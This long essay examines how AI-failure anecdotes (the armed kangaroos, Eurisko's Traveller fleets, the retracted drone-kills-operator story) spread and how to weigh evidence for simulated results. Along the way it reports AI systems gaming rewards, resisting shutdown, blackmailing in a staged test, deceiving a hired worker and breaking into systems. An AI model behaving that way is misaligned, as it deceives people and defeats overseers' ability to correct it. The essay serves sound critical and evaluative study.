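The kangaroo story began to circulate in 1999. Programmers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation supposedly needed kangaroos in a helicopter simulator, because a startled herd can give away a helicopter's position. To save work, they reused the infantry code and changed the picture. During a demonstration for visiting Americans, the pilots flew low over the herd. The kangaroos scattered behind a hill and then launched about two dozen Stinger anti-aircraft missiles.

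comp.risks' *Australian virtual reality kanga-rues the day* sets the popular version of the kangaroo story beside a correction from someone who was there, Anne-Marie Grisogono. She headed the simulation group and had told the anecdote in a talk in Canberra. Her programmers had added animals to a detailed model of the outback "for a bit of extra fun", with no tactical purpose. They took the simulator's existing Stinger teams, set them to retreat when a helicopter approached, and made them look like kangaroos. On the first trial, in the laboratory, they found they had forgotten to remove the weapons and the instruction to fire.

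No visitors were present. Nobody had chosen a projectile, so the kangaroos fired the simulator's default object, a large multicoloured beachball. Grisogono had left the beachballs out of her talk, so listeners who heard about armed Stinger teams had good reason to imagine missiles.

Snopes' *Shoot Me Kangaroo Down, Sport* rates the story "True", although its text lists the tactical purpose, the corner-cutting and the American audience as inventions. A reader who looks only at the rating would believe the part about the missiles. The place and date had also changed, from Canberra on 6 May to Melbourne on 15 June. In *Air Defence Kangaroo's*, a thread on a pilots' forum, the programmers keep the armed kangaroos to teach pilots to stay away, whereas Grisogono used to end her talk by assuring the audience that the kangaroos had been disarmed. The pilot who posted that version added that it "may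 be an urban myth but who cares". Another pilot, who had heard the story around 2002, remembered the beachball.

The kangaroos in this scripted simulation did no learning and followed rules that programmers had written for soldiers, so the fault was an ordinary mistake in reusing code. The story most resembles Hamilton's in how it became public. In both cases an official told an anecdote in a talk, listeners published it, and the official then corrected it. Grisogono said that there had been no audience and no missiles, but confirmed that the program had run and explained the mistake step by step. Hamilton said that no simulation had been run.

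### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko left a much fuller record. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, entered the program in a 1981 tournament of Traveller, which it won. In this science-fiction game, each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains how the program worked. He typed in 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered the fleet, simulated battles between the variants and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Every morning Lenat deleted the rules he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the victory 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

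The winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, thickly armoured and equipped with many small missiles. Most opponents brought about twenty large ships. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire reduced Eurisko's side from 96 ships to 81 and the other side from 20 to 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko's side had 46 ships left and the other side had 1.

Eurisko also found a way to avoid losing. A small ship that was too agile to hit could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then restart, as often as necessary. Lenat pointed this out to the other finalist, who did some calculations and surrendered. Another trick exploited a rule that cut a damaged ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. A ship that needed 99 people and carried 101 would drop to 100 after the first hit and fight on unharmed.

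Lenat described such discoveries as "loopholes" in the rules with little application to real naval design. Exploiting a rulebook in this way is a clear case of specification gaming. Reward hacking also occurred inside Eurisko's own scoring system. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a rule whose rating kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

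Readers can check much of the 1981 account. A Traveller magazine printed the fleet, and *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a forum discussion, reproduces the list. It has 96 ships in six classes, and 75 of them are armoured missile carriers with the agility that Lenat reported. At full price the fleet costs 1.23 trillion credits, which breaks the budget. A 20% discount on repeat copies of a design would bring the total to 0.998 trillion, just under the limit, which suggests that the list is the real entry. The crew trick is harder to confirm because none of the listed crews numbers 101. However, the figure for one class is missing, and Lenat may have had his 1982 fleet in mind.

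A second document, from the organisers' side, is Housman's (1982) *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of changes for the coming season. A copy dated 4 February 1982 survives among Lenat's files. Housman wrote that "Rocks", cheap ships made from hollowed-out asteroids, had won in 1981 with nuclear missiles. He proposed remedies for ships that were impossible to hit and wanted to abolish repairs during tournament play. The draft supports Lenat's description of the fleet and of the loopholes the organisers tried to close. It does not mention Eurisko, so it is not evidence of who or what designed the ships.

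Lenat later told Johnson that the organisers had announced the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the tournament, too late for a new search. That may be true of the final version, but he had apparently already had a detailed draft for five months.

The main evidence for the 1982 victory is Lenat's account. He described a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships, but players have searched for the fleet list without success. Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, started a thread on a Traveller forum to find it. One participant noted that Eurisko's fleet reportedly destroyed its own ships to avoid penalties, which the published rules don't mention. The participant concluded that the organisers or a referee must have added rules, and Pete agreed that it sounded like a referee's ruling on the day.

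The title of national champion is also somewhat exaggerated. According to *Note to Self* (2025), a war-gamer's attempt to sort fact from folklore, there were three tournaments in 1981, with three different winners and no play-off between them.

In November 2023, after Lenat's death, Stanford's old computer archive unlocked his files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) reported finding Eurisko there, along with files on Traveller, and another enthusiast soon ran the program with almost no changes. *Eurisko lives*, a thread on the players' forum, says that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller part later. Eurisko therefore existed and works, but showing that it could produce the winning fleet would take a new run with the 1981 rules and a person to make the kind of deletions Lenat made each morning.

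It is unclear how much the program contributed to the victory. The forum discussion that reproduces the fleet list began with the suspicion that the game was easy to beat for anyone who could simulate many battles. The second-place fleet supports this suspicion. Lenat himself reported that it was similar but less extreme, and nobody has suggested that a computer designed it. Housman also wrote that rocks had won "tournaments", in the plural, but *Note to Self* describes the winning fleets at the other two events as conventional.

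The oddest change came from Lenat, who told the *New Yorker* in 2009 that the first fleet had consisted of a vast number of small ships with "absolutely no defense and no mobility", as *Rules and Game Conventions* quotes the article. A reader called jonoff compared this with Johnson's description of heavily armoured ships and concluded that either Lenat had forgotten or the older article was wrong. The printed fleet list confirms the older article. Lenat misremembered the most important feature of the fleet he had entered almost thirty years earlier, which is a reason for caution about Fredkin's recollection after fifty years.

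| Story | Best source | What changed in retelling | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Fredkin's memory of his own remark, about 50 years later | Almost everything, including the kind of weather | A 1964 paper on a tank detector, with no mention of the failure |
| Kangaroos | Grisogono, who was present | Purpose, audience and projectile; the forgotten weapons stayed | Her written account |
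| Eurisko, 1981 | Lenat's paper, two years later | Armour disappeared by 2009 | Fleet list, draft rule changes, source code |
| Eurisko, 1982 | Lenat's paper, a year later | Self-destroying ships, a move missing from the published rules | Source code, but no fleet list |
| Drone | Hamilton's quoted words, which he withdrew | Hamilton became an eyewitness; the penalty disappeared | Reports of the talk and the correction |

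The drone story's source looks most like that of the kangaroo story, because a senior official with direct knowledge of the field told it under his own name. Its surviving evidence looks more like that of the tank story. This can change, as the Eurisko files were in an archive for four decades before anyone outside could read them.

### After 2 June 2023

News outlets handled Hamilton's correction differently. In The War Zone's headline, Hamilton "now" says the drone was something else, so readers learn of the retraction before the original story. The Tom's Hardware headline describes a simulation that "reportedly turned on its human operator". Vice appended each new statement to its article.

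IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* appeared after the correction but opens with a colonel who "described a simulation". It recounts the operator's death, the lost points and the attack on the tower before mentioning that there was no simulation. The next sentence largely undermines the retraction by adding that OpenAI had already seen AI agents "acting the same way" in 2016. The example is the CoastRunners boat, which gamed its score but had no operator to attack.

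The Jabberwocking blog post *When AI goes rogue* first presented the story as the result of a "simulated wargame", a phrase that does not appear in Hamilton's quoted remarks. When the correction came, the blogger added it at the bottom, called it "very odd" and left the original text in place. The blogger pointed out that Hamilton had spoken repeatedly of training and of a simulation, while the corrected version included neither, and asked what had really happened.

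The comments underneath contain most of the arguments that specialists made that week. Several readers noticed that a drone that needs permission to fire gains nothing by killing the person who grants it. One wrote that the account read like someone imagining what could go wrong. Another thought the conference was real but the drone's targeting made little sense, and bet that the story would turn out to be a joke.

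Another commenter gave a new origin for the story, saying that someone who claimed to know the group responsible had described it as a worst-case wargame with no AI involved. Branwen found the same friend-of-a-friend sourcing throughout the tank stories. The account also contradicts the official correction, which placed the thought experiment outside the military. It may still be true, since Jack Shanahan had guessed something similar, but the commenter named nobody, so no one can follow it up.

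### Why the story lasts

Part of the explanation is that detail makes a story more convincing when logic says it should do the opposite. Two things can never be more likely to happen together than one of them is alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

If a reader thinks it 60% likely that a simulated drone killed its operator, and 50% likely that such a drone would then attack the tower, the whole story is 30% likely.

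People often judge a more detailed story to be more probable than a simpler one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy.

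Critics have objected that the students may have understood "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist, in which case their answer was sensible. Another experiment in the same paper is less open to this objection, because no participant saw both options. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. They asked a second group for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

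In Hamilton's story, each step explains the next. The drone attacks because the operator is in the way, the trainers respond with a penalty, and the drone then attacks the tower because of the penalty. These explanations make the story seem more believable than a bare claim that a drone hit its operator.

A detail can make an account more credible if someone inventing the story would be unlikely to think of it, as with the beachballs. The tower doesn't add credibility in this way, because anyone who reasons about a drone penalized for killing its operator will soon think of attacking the communication link, and a few lines of arithmetic lead to the same step. The tower therefore fits a thought experiment as well as a test, and should not make anyone more confident that software ran.

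Readers who have already accepted an explanation may keep using it after it is corrected. For *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one reported that the closet had been empty. Many participants understood the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke or the explosions. They did so less when the messages gave evidence of another cause, such as arson.

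Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies of this kind. On average, a correction removed most of the false information's influence, but not all of it. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original claim, and worse when that source was credible or people had heard the claim several times. Hamilton corrected himself, which should have helped, but he was a highly credible source, and the story had already spread for at least a day and been repeated thousands of times.

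The correction was also a weak replacement for the original story, because readers learned from it that the test had not happened, but not why an officer would say "we were training it in simulation" or whose thought experiment it was. The blogger at Jabberwocking had trouble with these omissions. Grisogono's correction included a complete account of how the kangaroos came to be armed, which may be why at least one pilot still remembered the beachball years later.

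Headlines add to the problem. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker and colleagues (2014) gave people articles with either accurate or slightly misleading headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in a year but fallen by 10% over a decade, and its headline stressed one of the two figures. Misleading headlines impaired readers' memory of the article or the conclusions they drew from it, even though the article contained the correct information. A misleading headline about a killer drone can likewise weaken the effect of a retraction in the middle of the article.

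Military stories have a further complication, because some readers expect the military to lie. Gizmodo had wondered about a cover-up, and a reader at Jabberwocking put "mis-speak" in sceptical quotation marks. This suspicion need not be foolish. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the test did or did not take place, and expects the Air Force to deny it for certain if it did not and with a probability of 80% if it did. After the denial, the chance that the test took place is

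$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.44$$

so the denial has moved this reader by only six percentage points. The mistake would be to go further and count the denial as evidence for the test. That would make sense only if the Air Force were more likely to deny a real test than an imaginary one.

Many tellers also think it doesn't matter whether the story is true. A programmer who retold the tank story in 1998 said it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem so well. Hamilton argued similarly in his correction when he said that no test was needed to see that the outcome was plausible. Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, because a myth cannot show how common a fault is or help anyone test a remedy, and documented cases are available. His argument also applies to the drone story, since published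 experiments now include agents trained to disable an off switch or kill a simulated shopkeeper.

### Tests reported as events

Those experiments carry a different risk, that readers will mistake a staged test for something that happened in the world. In an early example from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They wanted to see whether people would notice the fault when a new tool showed them which parts of an image the classifier had used. Branwen found that an article published a year later presented the story as a warning about a network that had gone wrong by itself.

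News coverage of language models has blurred the same line. In May 2025 Anthropic published its safety tests of Claude Opus 4, which included the scenario with the fictional emails and the affair. TechCrunch reported in its headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC that an AI system "resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both headlines use the present tense, as if the model regularly did this to real engineers. Both outlets explained in their articles that the company in the scenario was fictional. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to resort to blackmail or accept its replacement.

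Unlike in the drone story, these tests took place and the model did write the threats. A reader who forgets that researchers invented the emails has the facts half right, and there is nothing to retract that would correct the mistake. A headline can avoid the confusion with one or two words. Tangermann's 2026 article on Anthropic's reward-seeking model includes "Deliberately Trained" in its title, and Kezin and colleagues began their title with "We Gave Five AIs a Robot".

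Readers can also be too skeptical. Someone who has learned to discount anything that happened "in a simulation" would have dismissed the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during supposedly simulated tests.

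## Weighing a reported simulation result

A reader might start by asking whether the reported behaviour makes sense, though plausible behaviour is much weaker evidence than it seems that anyone ran the simulation. The behaviour in Hamilton's story makes sense because, under a veto rule with suitable rewards, a drone scores more by killing its operator than by obeying.

A sound mechanism makes a result more likely to occur in a real simulation, but it also makes the result a better illustration for a speaker to invent. Hamilton told his story to make a point about ethics. DefenseScoop quotes him as saying that "you can't have a conversation about artificial intelligence" without it. A speaker with that aim would choose an example with a sound mechanism, whether it was real or invented.

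Checking whether the mechanism in a story works can do a lot to discredit the story but little to confirm it. Suppose that the mechanism passes this check in 95% of real results and 80% of invented ones. A reader who began with a 50% chance that the run was real should raise it to 54% if the mechanism passes and lower it to 20% if it fails.

Gelman and Basbøll (2014), in *When do stories work?*, set a similar test for anecdotes in social science. They argue that a story is useful for testing theories only if existing theories explain it badly and its details are too well established to alter. They use a story told by the organisation theorist Karl Weick as a bad example. In it, soldiers in the Alps find their way back to camp with a map of the Pyrenees. Weick took the story from a source he did not credit, and without a source it could be retold to support contradictory lessons. Their good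 example is Robert Axelrod's study of cooperation between enemies in the trenches of the First World War, which he documented so carefully that a critic could dispute his analysis with details from his own account.

The tank story fails this test because the network detects sunshine in some versions and clouds in others. Hamilton's words are more consistently reported, but existing theory easily explains the drone behavior he described, and he himself called the outcome plausible.

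### An illustrative calculation

Other clues separate the two explanations better than plausibility does, and a reader can combine them using Bayes' rule. For each clue, the reader estimates how likely it would be if someone ran a simulation, and how likely it would be if Hamilton told a hypothetical as fact. The reader divides the first number by the second to get the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by all the ratios gives the final odds.

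The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and they start from even odds. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) gives readers who remember the headlines a reason to distrust any feeling that even odds are too low. In its online experiments, false numbers had little or no effect on what people believed, while false stories still had a substantial effect.

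| Clue | Chance if someone ran a simulation | Chance if it was a hypothetical | Ratio | Probability of a real run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person wording | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.00 | 75% |
| Retraction and denial | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Missing technical detail | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 30% |
| Awkward design | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 15% |

In one line, the calculation is

$$1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.95} \times \frac{0.4}{0.9} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.18$$

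Odds of 0.18 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.18/1.18, or about 15%.

Hamilton's wording favours a real run, because "We were training it in simulation" is a natural way to describe one. A speaker describing a thought experiment could use the same words if he forgot to say "imagine", but that should happen less often. The denial favours a hypothetical story, because the Air Force and Hamilton would almost certainly say the story was hypothetical if it was, whereas after a real Air Force test both would have had to make false statements.

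*Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding* (2017), a paper on how courts compare competing accounts, separates missing evidence from gaps, which helps in weighing the third clue. Evidence is missing when an account implies that it should be available and it isn't. The lack of public log files hardly counts as missing evidence, since the military often keeps such files private. A gap is a place where the account itself should be more specific. Hamilton's omits several such details, including the name of the programme and the number of runs. A speaker describing a real test might leave these out of a short talk, so the table puts the chance of these omissions, if the test was real, at 0.4.

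The design is awkward because engineers building a weapon would normally block a shot at the operator, not just deduct points for it. Someone inventing an example can ignore this problem because they don't have to build a simulator.

### Where the answer could change

If the Air Force would have denied a real test anyway, and Hamilton would have gone along with it, the chance of a denial after a real test rises from 0.3 to 1, and the final probability rises from 15% to about 38%. The other three clues give 36% without the denial, so a denial that was certain to come barely changes the probability. It raises it slightly only because the chance of a denial after a hypothetical is 0.95 in the table, not 1.

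The Air Force's denial matters so much partly because it comes from the people most likely to know. Reasonable readers also differ more about the denial than about any other clue. A reader who thinks officials would lie about a real test only one time in ten ends up with a 6% probability that the story is true, while one who thinks they would lie eight times in ten ends up with 32%, even if the two agree about every other clue.

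Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that once we know whether someone ran a simulation, learning one clue doesn't change how likely the others are. This is doubtful here because a speaker short of time might leave out both the technical details and the reason for the odd design, so the last two clues may partly overlap. Treating them as a single clue with a ratio of 0.43 gives 29% instead of 15%.

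Counting the same evidence twice can also make the answer too low. If a reader entered the Air Force's denial and Hamilton's correction as two separate clues, each with a ratio of 0.32, the result would be about 5%. But Hamilton and his press office had the same employer and faced the same embarrassment, so his correction adds less once the denial has been counted. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, recommends assessing such linked evidence jointly. It also shows that joint evidence can be stronger than its parts. For example, two witnesses who have never met are unlikely to invent the same strange story.

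The starting odds also matter. Odds of one to four give 4%, and three to one give 35%. A reader who suspects that a contractor ran the simulation should also raise the 0.3, since the Air Force could then have truthfully denied running it.

### What would count as evidence

Better evidence would make most of these judgements unnecessary. An investigator might ask for the following, roughly in this order:

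1. A named programme and simulator. A name gives other people something to look for, such as a contract, a budget or former staff, and if they find it, the setting at least was not imaginary. But a real name can lend credibility to an unrelated claim. Project VENOM existed at Eglin, which doesn't mean that its engineers trained a drone to hunt missile sites.
2. The reward function and the permission rule. With these, anyone can calculate whether the attack would have paid. An approval rule, for instance, would rule out any gain from killing the operator. Since anyone can also write suitable rules after the event, a dated copy is worth far more than a description.
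3. The number of runs and how often the drone attacked. These rule out a lucky hit by a drone that was firing at random. They mislead if the engineers report only their most striking run, or count thousands of flights by a single trained drone as thousands of separate results.
4. Logs or video. A recording made at the time protects against bad memory and against embellishment by later tellers. Video is easier to misread, because somebody chose the clip, and a scripted drone can look just like one that has learned.
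5. Code that others can run. Outsiders no longer have to trust anyone's account of what the program does. But code written after June 2023 would show only that such a simulation is possible.
6. An independent witness. A second person who saw the runs could rule out the possibility that Hamilton misunderstood or invented them. A colleague who had heard the story from Hamilton would add nothing, and even honest witnesses forget, as Lenat did with his fleet.

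Logs need to include the score as well as the drone's actions. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 recorded runs by language-model agents and found reward hacking in 314 of them. The agents usually did some legitimate work first, so checking only the start or the final answer would have missed the exploit. Some attempts relied on a weakness that the scoring program did not have, and the reviewers could recognise these only because separate scoring records had survived. In the drone case, a log showing only that a missile hit the operator would not establish whether the vetoes stopped and the score rose.

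A witness's report of a log is worth much less than the log. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, measures the difference with a "lie factor", λ. This is the chance that a witness reports evidence that does not exist, divided by the chance that the witness correctly reports evidence that does. Let p be the probability that the evidence exists if someone ran the simulation, and q the probability that it exists if nobody did. The witness's report then multiplies the odds by

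$$\frac{p + \lambda(1-p)}{q + \lambda(1-q)}$$

Suppose p is 0.9 and q, which allows for a forgery, is 0.001. An investigator who has the log can multiply the odds by 900, which raises the earlier 15% to over 99%. If the investigator has only a witness who claims to have seen the log, and λ is 0.1, the factor drops to about 9 and the probability rises only to 62%. The witness's claim can multiply the odds by at most 1/λ, or 10, however convincing the log is.

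### How many runs are enough

Two drones trained in the same way can behave differently, because training involves many random choices, which depend on a starting number called the seed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) warned early on, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, that this randomness makes published results hard to reproduce and interpret.

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task that differed only in the random seed. In one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs with a widely used algorithm failed. The usual summary, an average plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that did not include the failed runs. If 30% of drones learned to attack their operators and the rest obeyed, a report of the average score could hide the attacks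 in the same way.

A few runs that agree can also mislead. *CRAX* (2026) compared results from 3 and 20 seeds on eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to agree closely, but the next 17 contradicted them. If three separately trained drones all attack, the true share that learn to attack could still be as low as 37%, because that share would produce three out of three about one time in twenty.

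How many runs researchers need depends on the size of the effect. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for models that have already had their basic training, an improvement of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds for each version compared, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. The number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so for an improvement of δ points it is roughly

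$$n \approx \frac{400}{\delta^2}$$

These figures depend on how much that study's runs varied. A claim that a penalty reduced attacks from 12% to 10% would need about a hundred runs with the penalty and a hundred without it. A change from never attacking to nearly always attacking would show up in far fewer runs. Hamilton's account includes no attack rates.

Other people can sometimes recreate a result exactly if they have the original seed. *GzDRL* (2026) reports five training runs on a hovering task in Gazebo, a robot simulator. When all five used the same seed, they produced identical networks at every saved stage. With different seeds, no two matched, and the final scores varied by about 7%. An exact match would be excellent evidence that a log from 2023 was genuine, but not that the behaviour was common, because repeated runs with one seed count as only one result.

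### Standards for reporting tests

Researchers and governments have begun to write down what a report on an AI test should contain. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A month later, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warned that common ways of analysing test results can rest on unstated assumptions or misstate how uncertain the results are.

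*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written in consultation with 23 experts, is one of the more detailed standards for reporting AI tests. It covers tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but much of its checklist would also suit a drone simulation. A report should give the exact version of the system, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the results under alternative conditions and what finding would prove its conclusion wrong. McCaslin and colleagues note that the standard covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was.

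They recommend that when publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer show it to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the public report. An inspector with a security clearance could do this for a military drone simulation, confirming the number of runs and the permission rule without revealing tactics against enemy missile sites.

Unpublished tests are another problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to explain what legal or strategic limits kept results from publication and how they deal with selective reporting. If a laboratory had trained 40 drones and reported only on the one that attacked, even a full and accurate report on that drone would mislead readers.

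*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, asks testers to record every change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a record would show whether engineers had adjusted a simulator until the drone attacked. But the document deals mainly with what models can do. It leaves out tests of how they tend to behave and tests of agents that use tools over many steps, and an experiment on whether an AI attacks its supervisor would usually involve both.

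### Once, often, unprompted and in the real world

"The drone killed its operator in a simulation" can suggest that the behaviour happened once, that it happens often, that nobody engineered it, or that it could also happen outside the simulator. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A single well-documented run is enough to show that something happened once, but readers still need to know what the people involved did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses the well-known story that OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. The full transcript is not public, so it is unclear what other help the model had.

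To show that a behaviour happens often, researchers need a rate and something to compare it with. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticise a study of models cheating at chess for including unexpected moves in its definition of a hack, since these may just have been bad moves. They accept the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. For the drone, the natural comparison is a second group of drones trained under an approval rule. If these drones kill as many operators as the first group, the vetoes are not the cause.

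Testers can engineer a behaviour without noticing, which makes it harder to establish whether anyone did. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herb Terrace tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. His recordings of the sessions showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. For tests that give a model conflicting instructions, they suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless cover story, such as contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over a shutdown, the shutdown result is less alarming.

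Dated design documents could show whether the engineers put the operator on the map hoping the drone would attack or for some other purpose. Their intent affects how strong a warning the result provides, but even in a deliberate safety experiment, the drone could have found the attack by itself.

Repeated runs in one simulator, however many, cannot show that a behaviour would occur outside it. The program that landed a simulated plane by overflowing the computer's arithmetic could not have landed a real plane that way. A simulation can also miss a behaviour that occurs in the real task, as with Langlois and Everitt's agent, which cheated only in the real task. Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on the simulator by changing the simulator, or by flying a real aircraft with simulated weapons and a simulated operator. Real incidents, such as the break-ins by Claude models, are even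 stronger evidence.

### Four cases compared

Checking for the same list of evidence gives very different results for the drone, the gridworld in which a robot blocks a camera, Palisade Research's test of whether models allow a shutdown, and the tank-spotting network.

| Evidence | Drone | Camera gridworld | Shutdown test | Tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named programme or simulator | None | Camera Dropbox | 13 named models | None in most versions |
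| Rules and rewards | Points for killing threats; permission rule unclear | Published in full | Test instructions published | None |
| Runs and rates | None | 91.5% hacking, from averages over ten trials | Over 100,000 trials, with rates by model and instruction | None |
| Logs or video | None | Results data released | Google DeepMind analysed its model's written reasoning in its own version | None |
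| Code others can run | None | Public | Public; BlueDot used it | None |
| Independent witness | None; Hamilton withdrew his account | Heath reran the planning version | BlueDot and Google DeepMind ran their own tests | None; Fredkin remembers only suggesting the fault |

The gridworld also began as a hypothetical. A reader commenting on Armstrong's original post, *A toy model of the control problem*, suggested building it "to show sceptics", and several people did. Armstrong later made a video, and *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version* came with a script that anyone may reuse. Armstrong never presented the puzzle as a test that had taken place, so there was nothing to retract, and each new version added evidence. Farquhar and colleagues describe their code as a reference for others to build on.

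That evidence firmly supports two of the four claims, that the robot blocks the camera and that it does so often. The programmers designed a simulation that rewards blocking the camera, though nobody showed the robot how to do it. The results can't show what a robot would do in a real warehouse.

The shutdown test supports the same two claims for particular models and instructions. It is still disputed whether the testers engineered the resistance, since it mostly disappeared when Google DeepMind clarified the instructions. The tests ran on working computer systems, so they were closer to ordinary use than a gridworld is, but the tasks and the shutdown were artificial.

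The tank story supports none of the claims, and neither does the drone story on the present record. A dated log with the reward function could quickly support the claim that the drone attack happened once in simulation, but the engineers would still have to explain why they put an operator on the simulated map.
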